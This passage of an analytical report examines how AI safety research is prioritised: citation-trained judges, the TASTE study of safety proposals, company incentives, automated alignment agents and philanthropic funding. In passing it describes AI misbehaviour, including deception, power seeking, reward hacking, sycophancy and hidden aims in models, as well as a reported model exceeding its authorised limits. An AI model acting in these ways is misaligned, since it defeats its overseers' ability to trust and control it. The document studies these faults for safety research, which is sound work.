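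This is strong evidence that a model can learn what research communities reward. Tong and colleagues argue that the reward is worth copying by citing the philosopher David Hume, who held that a standard of taste can come from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Citation counts reflect the judgments of anyone who publishes, and give more weight to people who publish more. They leave out the judgments of people whom a biased algorithm has refused a loan, unless they also publish.

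Citations also favour work that other researchers can use. A dataset that any doctoral student could download would probably collect far more citations than a test for deceptive models that only three companies could run, however many people the test protected. Citations favour larger fields too. In Silva's count, conference papers on fairness far outnumbered those on loss of control and similar dangers, so a new fairness paper has many more potential citers. A citation-trained ranking of conference papers might therefore favour work on present harms for a reason unrelated to how bad those harms are.

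Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations can miss work whose influence comes late, and that their controls can't remove every bias. Because they pair papers within a field, the model also gets no direct training in comparing fields, which a funder dividing a budget between them has to do.

They also used the trained judge to teach another model to propose ideas. That model writes several follow-up ideas for a paper, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. By majority vote, three strong language models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. But nobody carried out any of the ideas, and the win rate was 73.0% when a judge without citation training supplied the rewards, so most of the improvement didn't depend on citations.

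Other developers have built similar targets. *TastyBench* measures taste by how quickly a paper collects citations, which its developers suspect is a flawed proxy. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) combines bibliographic data into a seven-component index. A machine-learning procedure sets the weights, which are the same for physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology, medicine and finance. The benchmark's developers expect systems that prioritise ideas to need this kind of judgment. If those systems use the index, they will score cancer papers and finance papers with the same formula, and doctors and patients will have had no say in it.

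*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead scores models by how closely their research proposals match later publications. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from the literature as it stood in 2025, and their scores depended on how closely these matched what the same research communities published in 2026. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) object in *What Proves You Wrong* that this method rewards a model for recovering the one path that research happened to take. Khosrowi's distinction between likely and worthwhile research applies here too. *IdeaTaste* partly answers the objection with a review in which experts didn't know who wrote each proposal. The AI proposals that no human paper resembled did worst, so for current models they look more like weak ideas than missed opportunities, although reviewers may also mark an idea down because it is unfamiliar.

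### What senior scientists find interesting

In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) had a narrower group of judges, 110 Max Planck group leaders, rate ideas from their system, SciMuse. They collected the ratings around the start of 2024 on ideas written by GPT-4, so the study is now mostly outdated as a measure of what machines can do. It is still one of the largest records of what senior scientists want from such a tool.

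In Gu and Krenn's study, a system paired two research group leaders, and GPT-4 proposed a joint project based on their recent papers. One of the two then rated the proposal from 1, "not interesting", to 5, "very interesting". The mean of the 4,451 ratings was 2.40, and the most common rating was 1. Of the 267 leaders invited, 244 worked at natural-science institutes. Of the 110 who took part, 104 worked at such institutes and the other six came from the social sciences and humanities, so a system trained on these ratings would mostly learn what natural scientists find interesting.

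The study also tested whether experts find ideas with higher predicted citations more interesting. For a third of the ideas, the system gave GPT-4 a pair of scientific concepts that another model expected to be highly cited. Another third started from random concept pairs, and the rest only from the titles of the leaders' papers. The ideas with high predicted citations had an average interest rating of 2.35 and the random ones 2.45, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The pattern was clearer in the underlying data, where concepts with more citations had higher predicted impact but produced ideas that the leaders found less interesting.

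A ranking by predicted citations could therefore reverse parts of a ranking by expert interest, even though Tong's model predicted reviewers' scores well. Both findings can hold because reviewers judge finished papers for a whole field, while the group leaders said what they personally would like to think about further. Gu and Krenn distinguish interest from importance, since an idea can be important but obvious.

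Leaders also gave lower ratings when the proposed partner worked further from their own field. The study doesn't show whether they disliked distant collaborations or simply preferred their own subject, but a prioritizer that learned either preference would tend to recommend more of what scientists already do. If most of its raters studied how models work internally, it would probably rank that research high regardless of what other research was needed.

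The ratings were hard to predict. Given one idea that a leader had rated 4 or 5 and one rated lower, GPT-4o put the better-rated idea first about 67% of the time. A small network trained on the ratings did so 63% of the time. About half of the network's top five suggestions were highly rated, compared with about a quarter of all ideas, so its ranking would still be useful to a scientist with time to read only five.

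In a later comparison, six physics group leaders rated ideas from GPT-5.2 at 2.58 on average, GPT-4's at 2.50, and ideas that doctoral students had each written in ten minutes at 2.47. These differences are within the noise. Newer models have improved much more at designing experiments for problems that someone else has chosen. Sherburn (2026) reports in *TasteVal* that Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts on eight such problems, equivalent to reaching the experts' results with less than half the computing power. But designing experiments is only one part of research taste, which also includes choosing the problem.

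### Ten safety researchers

The most direct evidence on alignment science comes from Anthropic. *TASTE* (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation; Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models can tell which of two safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers.

The candidate pool began with 93 proposals for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Full-time researchers at Anthropic, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote them. The proposals covered three areas. AI control develops ways to keep a system safe even if it works against its users. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave to study the fault. Scalable oversight is the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors. Some of the resulting questions concern attacks on products already in use, but none of the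 three areas is about discrimination or injury to users.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 infer questions that might have prompted these proposals, and added some questions of their own. For each of the final 45 questions, Claude wrote 80 proposals, and a series of filters reduced these to three. One filter scored each proposal by its resemblance to the closest of the 93 originals. The developers say this raised quality, by their own judgment, but reduced novelty. The proposal-writing instructions also excluded several topics, including collusion, and required that an idea "must be useful to anthropic". So before any rater saw them, the final 135 proposals already looked much like what three institutions were proposing.

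The ten raters came from MATS, a fellowship for AI safety researchers, and Constellation, an independent research centre, both of which receive philanthropic money. They had between six months and four years of experience. They were told to grade as if they were mentors choosing projects for Anthropic's programme. A 1 meant a typical language-model idea, and a 5 meant an idea worthy of a full-time alignment researcher, one that would make a good post on Anthropic's research blog. A rater who thought the programme should study different problems could not express that in a score.

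Four raters independently judged each question's three proposals and reported weak, medium or strong confidence. They then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by checking how often raters in one pair had the same preference as raters in the other, where guessing would give 50%.

Experienced raters with similar training, reading the same short proposals under the same instructions, agreed 53% of the time before discussion, barely more often than chance, and 49% of the time afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only among preferences that a rater held with strong confidence after discussion. That figure rests on 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 12 points either way.

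### What the filter removes

To build the final test, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one rater was strongly confident in both judgments after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs in total. The correct answer for each pair is that rater's preference. Other raters' scores agree with these answers 77% of the time.

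The filter removes most of the raters' judgments. Only 50 of the 135 proposals appear in the final pairs. Four of the ten raters supply none of the 92 answers. One supplies 38 and another 27, so two people decide 71% of the test. Without the limit on repeated proposals, one rater would have supplied 110 of 166 answers. The other raters mainly serve as a check on the few who supply most of the answers.

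The team recorded the discussions and used an AI model, Claude Fable 5, to sort 129 disagreements between raters by their main cause.

| Main cause of disagreement | Share | What might settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will work elsewhere or how future AI will behave | 23% | Experiments, though some may take years |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | No experiment |
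| One rater misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
| One rater didn't know about earlier work | 9% | Looking it up |
| The text confused both raters | 6% | Clearer writing |
| Uncertainty about how far a proposal had to answer its question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Other causes | 19% | Varies |

About a quarter of the disagreements came from misreadings and ignorance of earlier work, and a good procedure should remove those. But 44% came from different expectations or different weights. These differences are also the main reasons people who put catastrophic risk first would rank safety research differently from people who put present harms first. Here these differences divided raters whose proposals all came from one side of that debate.

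The filter selects for confidence and large gaps in score, and the developers chose these rules partly because they raised agreement. It doesn't discard a pair because other raters disagree, and in 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the other raters' scores contradict the official answer. Suppose one rater thinks the value of a test for hidden aims depends on how the next generation of models behaves, and reports medium confidence. Another is sure how they will behave and reports strong confidence. Only the second rater's preference can become an official answer, so where the future is the main uncertainty, the filter favours people who feel certain about it.

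Raters' confidence probably also depends on familiarity. The instructions sensibly let them skip questions outside their expertise, so established specialties get more confident judgments than new ones. A prioritizer trained on these labels would have less data on problems that few people study yet.

### How well models match the raters

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, whose accuracy ranged from 41% to 60%. Fable 5 scored highest and was the only one clearly above chance, though narrowly. It scored 48% when asked to think briefly and 60% with maximum effort.

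The gap between 60% and 77% is about 16 pairs. Four proposals appear ten times each, and on the 52 pairs without them the gap is smaller, with Fable 5 at 62% and people at about 70%. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. People probably still matched the labels better than any of the models, by an uncertain margin, and the order of the models probably means little.

Some errors had nothing to do with research. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by an average of up to 25 points, and less consistent models tended to score worse overall, even though the test averaged both orders. Models also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered its question, which the instructions told raters to ignore. This drove 42% of the models' explanations when both proposals answered the same question, and 5% when the questions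 differed. Hiding the question improved the accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on average, but this was tested on only 18 pairs.

Showing the models earlier ratings had mixed effects. The models often learned simple rules about a rater's favourite techniques. One explanation described the person who supplied 38 of the answers as a conservative scorer who disliked projects that relied heavily on synthetic data. A company that trained a prioritizer on labels like these might get a good imitation of one person's habits, and its users would have no obvious way to notice.

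The models' separate scores for importance, tractability and novelty suggest what the raters valued. In the test, importance meant how much a project's results would matter for making advanced AI safer. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, five leading models' importance scores had correlations of 0.07 to 0.23 with the raters' choices, compared with 0.36 to 0.51 for their novelty scores. Either the models score importance poorly or these raters gave novelty more weight. If the raters gave novelty more weight, a system that learned from them would tend to favour researchers who want new problems over users who need somebody to run a known test on a product they already have.

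### The case for relying on expert agreement

Baig and colleagues argue that researchers have to treat human judgment as the truth when nobody can verify the answer, as in research on risks from systems that don't exist yet. Since people often disagree, they look for the cases where people agree. A model that predicted expert preferences well could stand in for a colleague's feedback, which is scarce and slow.

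This defence is reasonable, and the alternatives don't replace expert judgment. Wang and colleagues require each proposal to state in advance what observation would prove it wrong. This makes proposals easier to compare fairly, but a proposal can have an excellent test for a question that hardly matters. Trying a proposal gives better evidence than reading it, and *rTaste* (2026) notes that judgments can change once somebody has done so. But funders can't try every proposal, and a successful experiment doesn't settle whose problem it should have addressed.

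The developers write that 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals are few and partly dependent on one another, that ten raters may not represent other safety researchers, and that some raters judged work outside their specialism. They recommend matching proposals more closely to raters' specialisms in future. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the LessWrong forum objected that the raters had too few resources to form a considered opinion. The timetable partly supports this objection, since raters had 90 minutes for 15 proposals before discussion, or six minutes per proposal.

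More time and better matching would reduce mistakes but wouldn't answer the objection about interests. Agreement is good evidence of quality when judges reach it independently. Ten people who trained in the same few places, read the same blogs and graded for the same programme may agree because a proposal is good or because they all learned to like that kind of proposal. The 77% figure is consistent with both explanations.

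### What a wider panel would show

A larger study could separate them by adding other kinds of judges. The developers would recruit ten raters from each of several communities, such as researchers on discrimination, investigators of online fraud, engineers who handle complaints about chatbots, and the safety researchers already on the panel. Each community would also contribute its own seed proposals, because otherwise the new raters could say only which study of AI control was best, not whether some of the money should go elsewhere.

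Everyone would then judge the same mixed set, with the same discussions, and the developers would report agreement within each community and between communities. If both figures were close to 77%, the labels would reflect qualities that people with very different concerns can recognise, and it would matter much less who sat on the panel. If raters agreed 77% of the time with their own community but only 50% with the others, a system trained on one panel would be almost useless for predicting the other communities' choices. A mixed result seems most likely, with broad agreement on whether a method is sound and much less on whether the problem deserves funding.

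The panel could also distinguish raters' expectations from their values by asking them to score importance, tractability and novelty separately and to give probabilities for a few checkable events, such as whether a leading model will hide its aims in a published test within two years. Raters who made the same forecasts but ranked the proposals in opposite orders would probably be weighing the criteria differently, while those whose rankings converged after seeing the same evidence would have disagreed mainly about facts. This would be a better test than Fable 5's classification of the recorded discussions, which depends on a model's interpretation of what people said.

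A wider panel would need a different filter. Suppose that eight of ten raters belong to one community and two to another, and that the communities have opposite preferences about a pair of proposals. Each member of the larger group would agree with seven of the nine other raters, and each member of the smaller group with only one. Developers who adjusted their rules to raise average agreement would have a reason to drop the smaller group's labels, even if both of its members were certain and well informed. They could avoid this by keeping each community's labels separate and producing a ranking from each. A funder could then see which proposals every group supports and which depend on whom the developers asked.

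## Do company aims decide which safety problems rank high?

The *TASTE* raters only imagined choosing projects for Anthropic's fellowship, whereas companies make real choices when they divide computing power and staff among safety problems. A prioritizer built inside a company would learn from those choices and from the papers that result. If the choices follow what helps the company sell products, avoid scandal and satisfy regulators, the ranking will too, even if nobody mentions profit in the instructions.

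### What the companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigns each to one category. Thirty-one papers dealt with better ways to train models on human judgments, 19 with interpretability, 10 with robustness and 9 with safety evaluations, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. Only one studied model organisms, which are models deliberately made faulty. None dealt mainly with AI control or with risks from interactions between AI systems.

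They then asked how each kind of work would benefit a company in reputation, regulation and usefulness. Training on human feedback does well on all three, because it began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful and less offensive. Model organisms do badly because the results could alarm the public, encourage new rules and make negligence easier to prove in court, since the company would have known about the fault.

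The counts fit these incentives fairly well, but the same three people counted the papers and assessed the incentives, so their predictions are a better test. They expected model organisms to stay unattractive to companies, although they thought Anthropic might continue with them anyway. By 2026, model organisms and AI control were two of the three areas in the fellowship proposals behind *TASTE*. One fellowship is weak evidence about companies in general, but it suggests the convictions of a company's staff can outweigh its commercial incentives. Interpretability may be another example. Anthropic produced most of the papers counted in that area, and Delaney and colleagues suspect the company's values and history explain this better than commercial incentives do.

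*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covered more institutions and a wider range of harms. It drew on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at the same three companies plus Meta, Microsoft and six American universities. A language model classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, 383 from companies and 795 from universities. When credit for each paper was split among its authors' institutions, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

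So companies didn't neglect safety as a whole. Strauss and colleagues object to the mix of safety research, which they found increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. They searched titles and abstracts for words linked to the risks of products already in use. The table gives their counts and the rate per 1,000 generative AI papers from each group.

| Topic of the keywords | Company papers | University papers | Companies, per 1,000 | Universities, per 1,000 |
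| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

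In total, these topics appear in about 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Universities, which don't sell chatbots, did only slightly better than the companies, whose neglect Strauss and colleagues call severe. The mix of topics gives more reason to suspect that company aims matter. Companies wrote about hallucinations and coding errors, which paying customers notice, at twice the universities' rate. They wrote about misinformation, which often harms people who are not their customers, at about a third of the universities' rate. No paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them.

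These numbers are small, and a keyword search is imprecise. It counts papers that mention clinicians even if they aren't about safety (only 26% of the medical papers were about safety), and it misses papers that describe the same problem in other words.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' research mix to commercial pressure and to a philosophy of existential risk that they trace to the origins of alignment research. Only the first is a profit motive, and the counts can't distinguish between the two. A founder who sincerely feared losing control of AI and a founder who wanted to avoid studying the product's harms could both favour pre-release alignment work.

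The comparison with universities has another weakness because the universities' low count may partly result from company decisions. Companies hold the records of what their products do, while outside researchers mostly see published incidents and small or old collections of conversations. A university psychologist who studies chatbot users needs logs that the company has reasons to withhold. Some experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research, and one wanted companies that do risky studies to follow more academic standards.

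Social media research offers a comparison from an industry with a longer record. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) links 49% of published work in that field to industry. These links are unusually common in misinformation research, especially experiments on people sharing false headlines, and sparse in research on how the platforms work. The results are consistent with funding having shifted attention from products to consumers, but don't prove it.

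### What the counts leave out

Companies don't publish everything they study. Delaney and colleagues point out that work on resisting attacks can help attackers, so companies may keep more of it private, while interpretability is fairly safe to publish. A company may also not want to share research that improves its products with competitors. So a category with few papers may be neglected, or companies may be withholding the work. Counting papers also gives a month's work by two people the same weight as a project that used a large cluster of chips. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent count of company papers for 2026, and Silva's more recent survey of conference papers doesn't separate companies from universities.

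Company priorities can still affect rankings that no company controls. In Strauss and colleagues' data, the companies' generative AI papers average 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. For safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the six universities. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), which covers about 49,800 conference papers from 1998 to 2022, reports that industry-funded papers increasingly cite one another. A university that used a prioritizer trained on citations could therefore favour topics that the companies had chosen. Some of the citation gap probably reflects better work or access to better models, but the prioritizer could not separate that part from the rest.

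### The pull of a score

Researchers also favour problems where they can measure progress, whether or not solving them is profitable. In Silva's survey, 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), all at the UK's AI Security Institute, explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* why this matters more for alignment than for most AI research. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Proving a theorem is crisp, while deciding what a paper's results imply is fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, such as judging whether a photograph shows a bus. The researchers call others hard to supervise because human judgment on them is systematically wrong.

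Researchers who want a more capable model can usually train it, test it on a benchmark (a standard set of scored problems), adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would do serious harm once people rely on it, and they can't safely find out by letting it try. They use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and must judge how much the results reveal about the real system. Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research and dividing resources between directions as tasks that are hard to supervise. People would therefore have trouble checking the work of a prioritizer for alignment science.

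An experiment from August 2026 shows how much AI agents can do when their results can be scored. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports work done during Anthropic's fellowship programme, in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten faults in small open-weight models. The faults were sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), obeying disguised harmful requests, obeying instructions hidden in documents, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the real goal) and concealing uncertainty. Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, ran each one for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the results.

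Each fault had three to five scored benchmarks. For every benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method closed 0.9, 0.6 and 0 of the three gaps, the ordinary average would be 0.5 but the geometric mean would be 0, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above 0.

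For all ten faults, the best-scoring methods also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents never saw. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a model close to commercial quality, an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, each of whom had published on at least one of the faults, to spend up to eight hours devising methods. The researchers produced 30 ideas covering seven faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the comparison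 as a direct contest.

In a second comparison, more relevant to prioritization, 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which they chose their own direction. If that result holds up, the important human decision in this kind of research is which faults get a benchmark, since the agents can then choose their own approach.

Costs also favor faults that have good benchmarks. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, not counting chips, and paid the researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. To a manager, a fault with good benchmarks would look like a two-day project, while one without them would need people for months. Any ranking that gives weight to feasibility would put the first ahead, and its lead would grow as agents improved.

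Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark only if it had at least 25 cases to score and the original model scored between 0.05 and 0.9, which left room for improvement. These rules are sensible for an experiment, but they exclude any fault that nobody has learned to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to work towards when a fault is new or was too minor in weaker models to justify a test. They also expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because capability researchers get feedback more easily.

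### Ten papers that count as one

Favouring scored problems could also make a company too confident in its models. In the plans Bowkis and colleagues examine, agents produce many pieces of evidence about the next model, and people or agents combine them into one estimate of whether that model is secretly pursuing its own aims. The estimate is unreliable if the pieces share a hidden flaw.

Suppose a company initially thinks its next model is equally likely to have hidden aims or not. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the model has none. If the papers are independent, the odds against hidden aims are 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and the chance of hidden aims is about 0.1%. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they provide no evidence and the chance stays at 50%. If the theory is sound but the papers all repeat essentially one finding, the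 odds are only 2 to 1, and the chance is 33%.

A prioritizer that scored proposals one at a time could rank all ten of these projects near the top and never fund an eleventh that used a different method. Chen and colleagues' agents tended to converge on similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods belonged to one family, and on power seeking 95% did. Their work is safer than the research that worries Bowkis and colleagues, because a method's success is measured by a benchmark rather than a person's impression. But somebody still has to decide how much to infer from a good benchmark score about a much more capable model.

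A company waiting to release a product has a commercial reason to accept the 0.1%.

### Are the scored problems also the profitable ones?

Company aims and safety priorities overlap a lot. A bank that buys an AI assistant doesn't want it to invent figures, leak customers' details or obey instructions hidden in an email, and all three faults are on Chen and colleagues' list. But the list also includes power seeking and social bias, and fixing those does less for sales. The examples below, sorted by rough judgment, show where company aims and safety priorities differ.

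| Problem | How easily can researchers score it? | Who bears the cost of a failure? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obeying instructions hidden in a document | Easily, with existing benchmarks | Customers, and soon the company |
| Social bias in what a model writes about people | Fairly easily, for the forms that benchmarks cover | Mostly the people it writes about |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | With difficulty, since it may take months to appear | Users, while the company may earn more from longer use |
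| Hidden aims in a more capable future model | Only through substitutes | Possibly everyone, including the company |

The second row is encouraging for people who put present harms first. Once a harm has a good test, agents can work on it cheaply even if the company has little to gain, so building the test could raise the problem's rank. The third row is the most worrying because both factors lower the problem's rank.

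A related suspicion is that safety scores rise as models become more capable. If so, a company could improve its safety record by building a better product, and a prioritizer that rewarded higher scores would fund product development. Chen and colleagues found some evidence against this when they tested each method's effect on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. For the ten reported methods, knowledge was flat or higher on eight faults and mathematics on seven. Instruction-following fell on all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Safety scores rose while general ability mostly stayed level or fell, so at least these benchmarks measure something other than general ability.

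The experiment started from a fixed model each time, though, so it doesn't show what happens between model generations. Researchers could find out by scoring many models on each safety benchmark and on a general capability index. If the index predicted nearly all the differences in safety scores, a rising safety score would be poor evidence that safety research had achieved anything, and a prioritizer should compare only models of similar ability.

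Company aims can also affect a ranking less obviously, through the capability check. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly reduced general ability, however much safer it made the model, though in practice the check detected only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. In the trial on the Claude model, they also rejected methods that made it refuse more harmless requests. Users dislike needless refusals too, so these rules don't serve only the company. But a hospital that would accept a less versatile model in return for fewer invented facts would want a different rule.

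### When safety failures cost the company

Some safety failures do cost companies money, as people who put catastrophic risk first point out. Delaney and colleagues mention the damage to Microsoft's reputation when its Bing chatbot threatened users. The costs became much larger in 2026. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. Anthropic moved engineers to security work. It also disclosed in its October filing for a stock market listing that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

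Delays like these are expensive. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, about 14 times the figure a year earlier, and demand was still growing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the filing downplays the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because the company wants investors to see a normal business. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own.

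These decisions are good evidence that a safety problem can stop a launch or a training run even when the company loses by it. They are much weaker evidence of which research problems rank high. Customers can't trust an assistant that exceeds its authority, and a company whose model is stolen loses its main asset. Both problems threaten the company as well as the public, so a company would have made the same decisions whether it ranked problems by overall danger or by danger to itself. It also matters whether Anthropic's engineers came from product teams, which would mean safety gained staff, or from alignment research, which would mean one safety problem gained staff at the expense of another.

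Problems that mainly harm people outside the company would be a better test. Strauss and colleagues cite lawsuits alleging that Character.ai's companion chatbots encouraged self-harm among teenagers. They add that Meta later allowed its own chatbots more explicit romantic role-play. Two episodes don't establish a pattern, but both involve the kind of problem where a company's interests can differ from its users'.

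### What research budgets would settle

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates that at least 73% of one leading laboratory's spending on computing power in 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure doesn't separate safety research from work on more capable models, so Gan's economic model assumes a 5% share for safety, close to the 6% that Anthropic reported for its research computing in one sample week. These figures don't show which safety problems received the money. Company pledges are also hard to track. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured, over four years, to aligning superintelligent systems. By September 2024 it had disbanded the team behind that effort, and Delaney and colleagues could not tell whether the work would continue.

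A more useful budget would list the computing power and staff time for each safety problem, including projects the company stopped or never published, and the proposals it turned down. Outsiders could then see whether publications are a fair guide to effort. For example, a company might publish ten papers on interpretability and none on emotional dependence, yet spend a third of its safety budget on dependence and keep the results private on its lawyers' advice. Someone counting papers would conclude that the company had neglected dependence, when the real complaint would be that it kept its results secret.

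Several years of budgets would also help separate the influence of the company's interests from that of available benchmarks. Among problems with equally good benchmarks, researchers could check whether spending followed the cost of failure to the company or the harm to other people. Among problems that cost the company about the same, they could check whether those with benchmarks got more. If spending on teenagers' safety rose only after the lawsuits, liability would be the most likely reason, but the company would deserve some credit if spending rose years earlier.

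Budgets would still depend on what a company labels as safety. Gan notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research and can advance capability, as training on human feedback did. Independent reviewers would need to classify a sample of projects without seeing the company's labels, and report separately the ones they couldn't agree on. If the disputed projects made up half the budget, a company could double its declared safety spending without changing what its researchers did.

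## Do a few philanthropic funders set the alignment agenda?

AI safety researchers outside the companies depend on outside funding, and most of the philanthropic money comes through Coefficient Giving. It mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. If a university or a nonprofit trained a prioritizer on past grants, much of what it learned would come from Coefficient's choices.

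### Measuring the concentration

The fullest recent figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects in public, is one of the smaller funders on its own list, and it warns that many of the numbers are best guesses.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Takes general applications? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
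| Coefficient Giving | Funder and adviser, mostly for Good Ventures | $409M | $1,000M | No, but has open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | $200M | No |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M | No |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with over a dozen donors | No figure | $100M | No |
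| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Fund backed by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and since 2026 by Moskovitz | $35M | $64M | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | New platform where several donors share evaluators | $0 | $45M | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | $15M | $40M | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | No |
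| Four smaller funders, including Manifund | Mostly small grants | $7M | $33M | Yes |
| Total | | $566M | $1,852M | |

On these figures Coefficient gave 72% of the money in 2025 and will give 54% in 2026. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each participant's percentage share and adds up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

AI safety philanthropy scores about 5,400 for 2025 and 3,300 for 2026 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration. A field with a single funder scores 10,000, and one with ten equal funders scores 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the equivalent number of equal funders, which is 1.9 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026. US competition authorities call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated in their 2023 merger guidelines.

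The 2025 share may be a little too high. Manifund has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and its table omits about $7 million from the Future of Life Institute. Its figure for Coefficient is the sum of two public grant lists, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a lower figure, $351 million, for technical AI safety, security and field-building. Using that figure and counting all of Astralis's $30 million in 2025 lowers the share to about 65%. Any grants that Coefficient did not publish would raise it.

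The 2026 column mixes money that funders will spend this year with money they have promised for later. Coefficient's $1 billion consists of commitments, including more than $70 million to Redwood Research over two years and $68 million to Epoch AI over three. Counting only one year of each grant still leaves Coefficient with about 52% of the 2026 total. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million adds more uncertainty because it is Manifund's estimate. The foundation announced in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in AI grants, but it had not published a list of them by November. Without the foundation, Coefficient's share would be 62% and the index about 4,200.

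Some money is also counted under the wrong funder, or twice. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, one of the four smaller funders. *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's interview with Tuna, reports that Coefficient also directed more than $200 million across all its causes in 2025 for people other than Moskovitz and Tuna. The research agenda depends more on who chooses the projects than on who pays for them. SFF's part-time recommenders, twelve of them in 2026, make different choices with Moskovitz's money than Coefficient's staff would, so his $29 million adds some variety.

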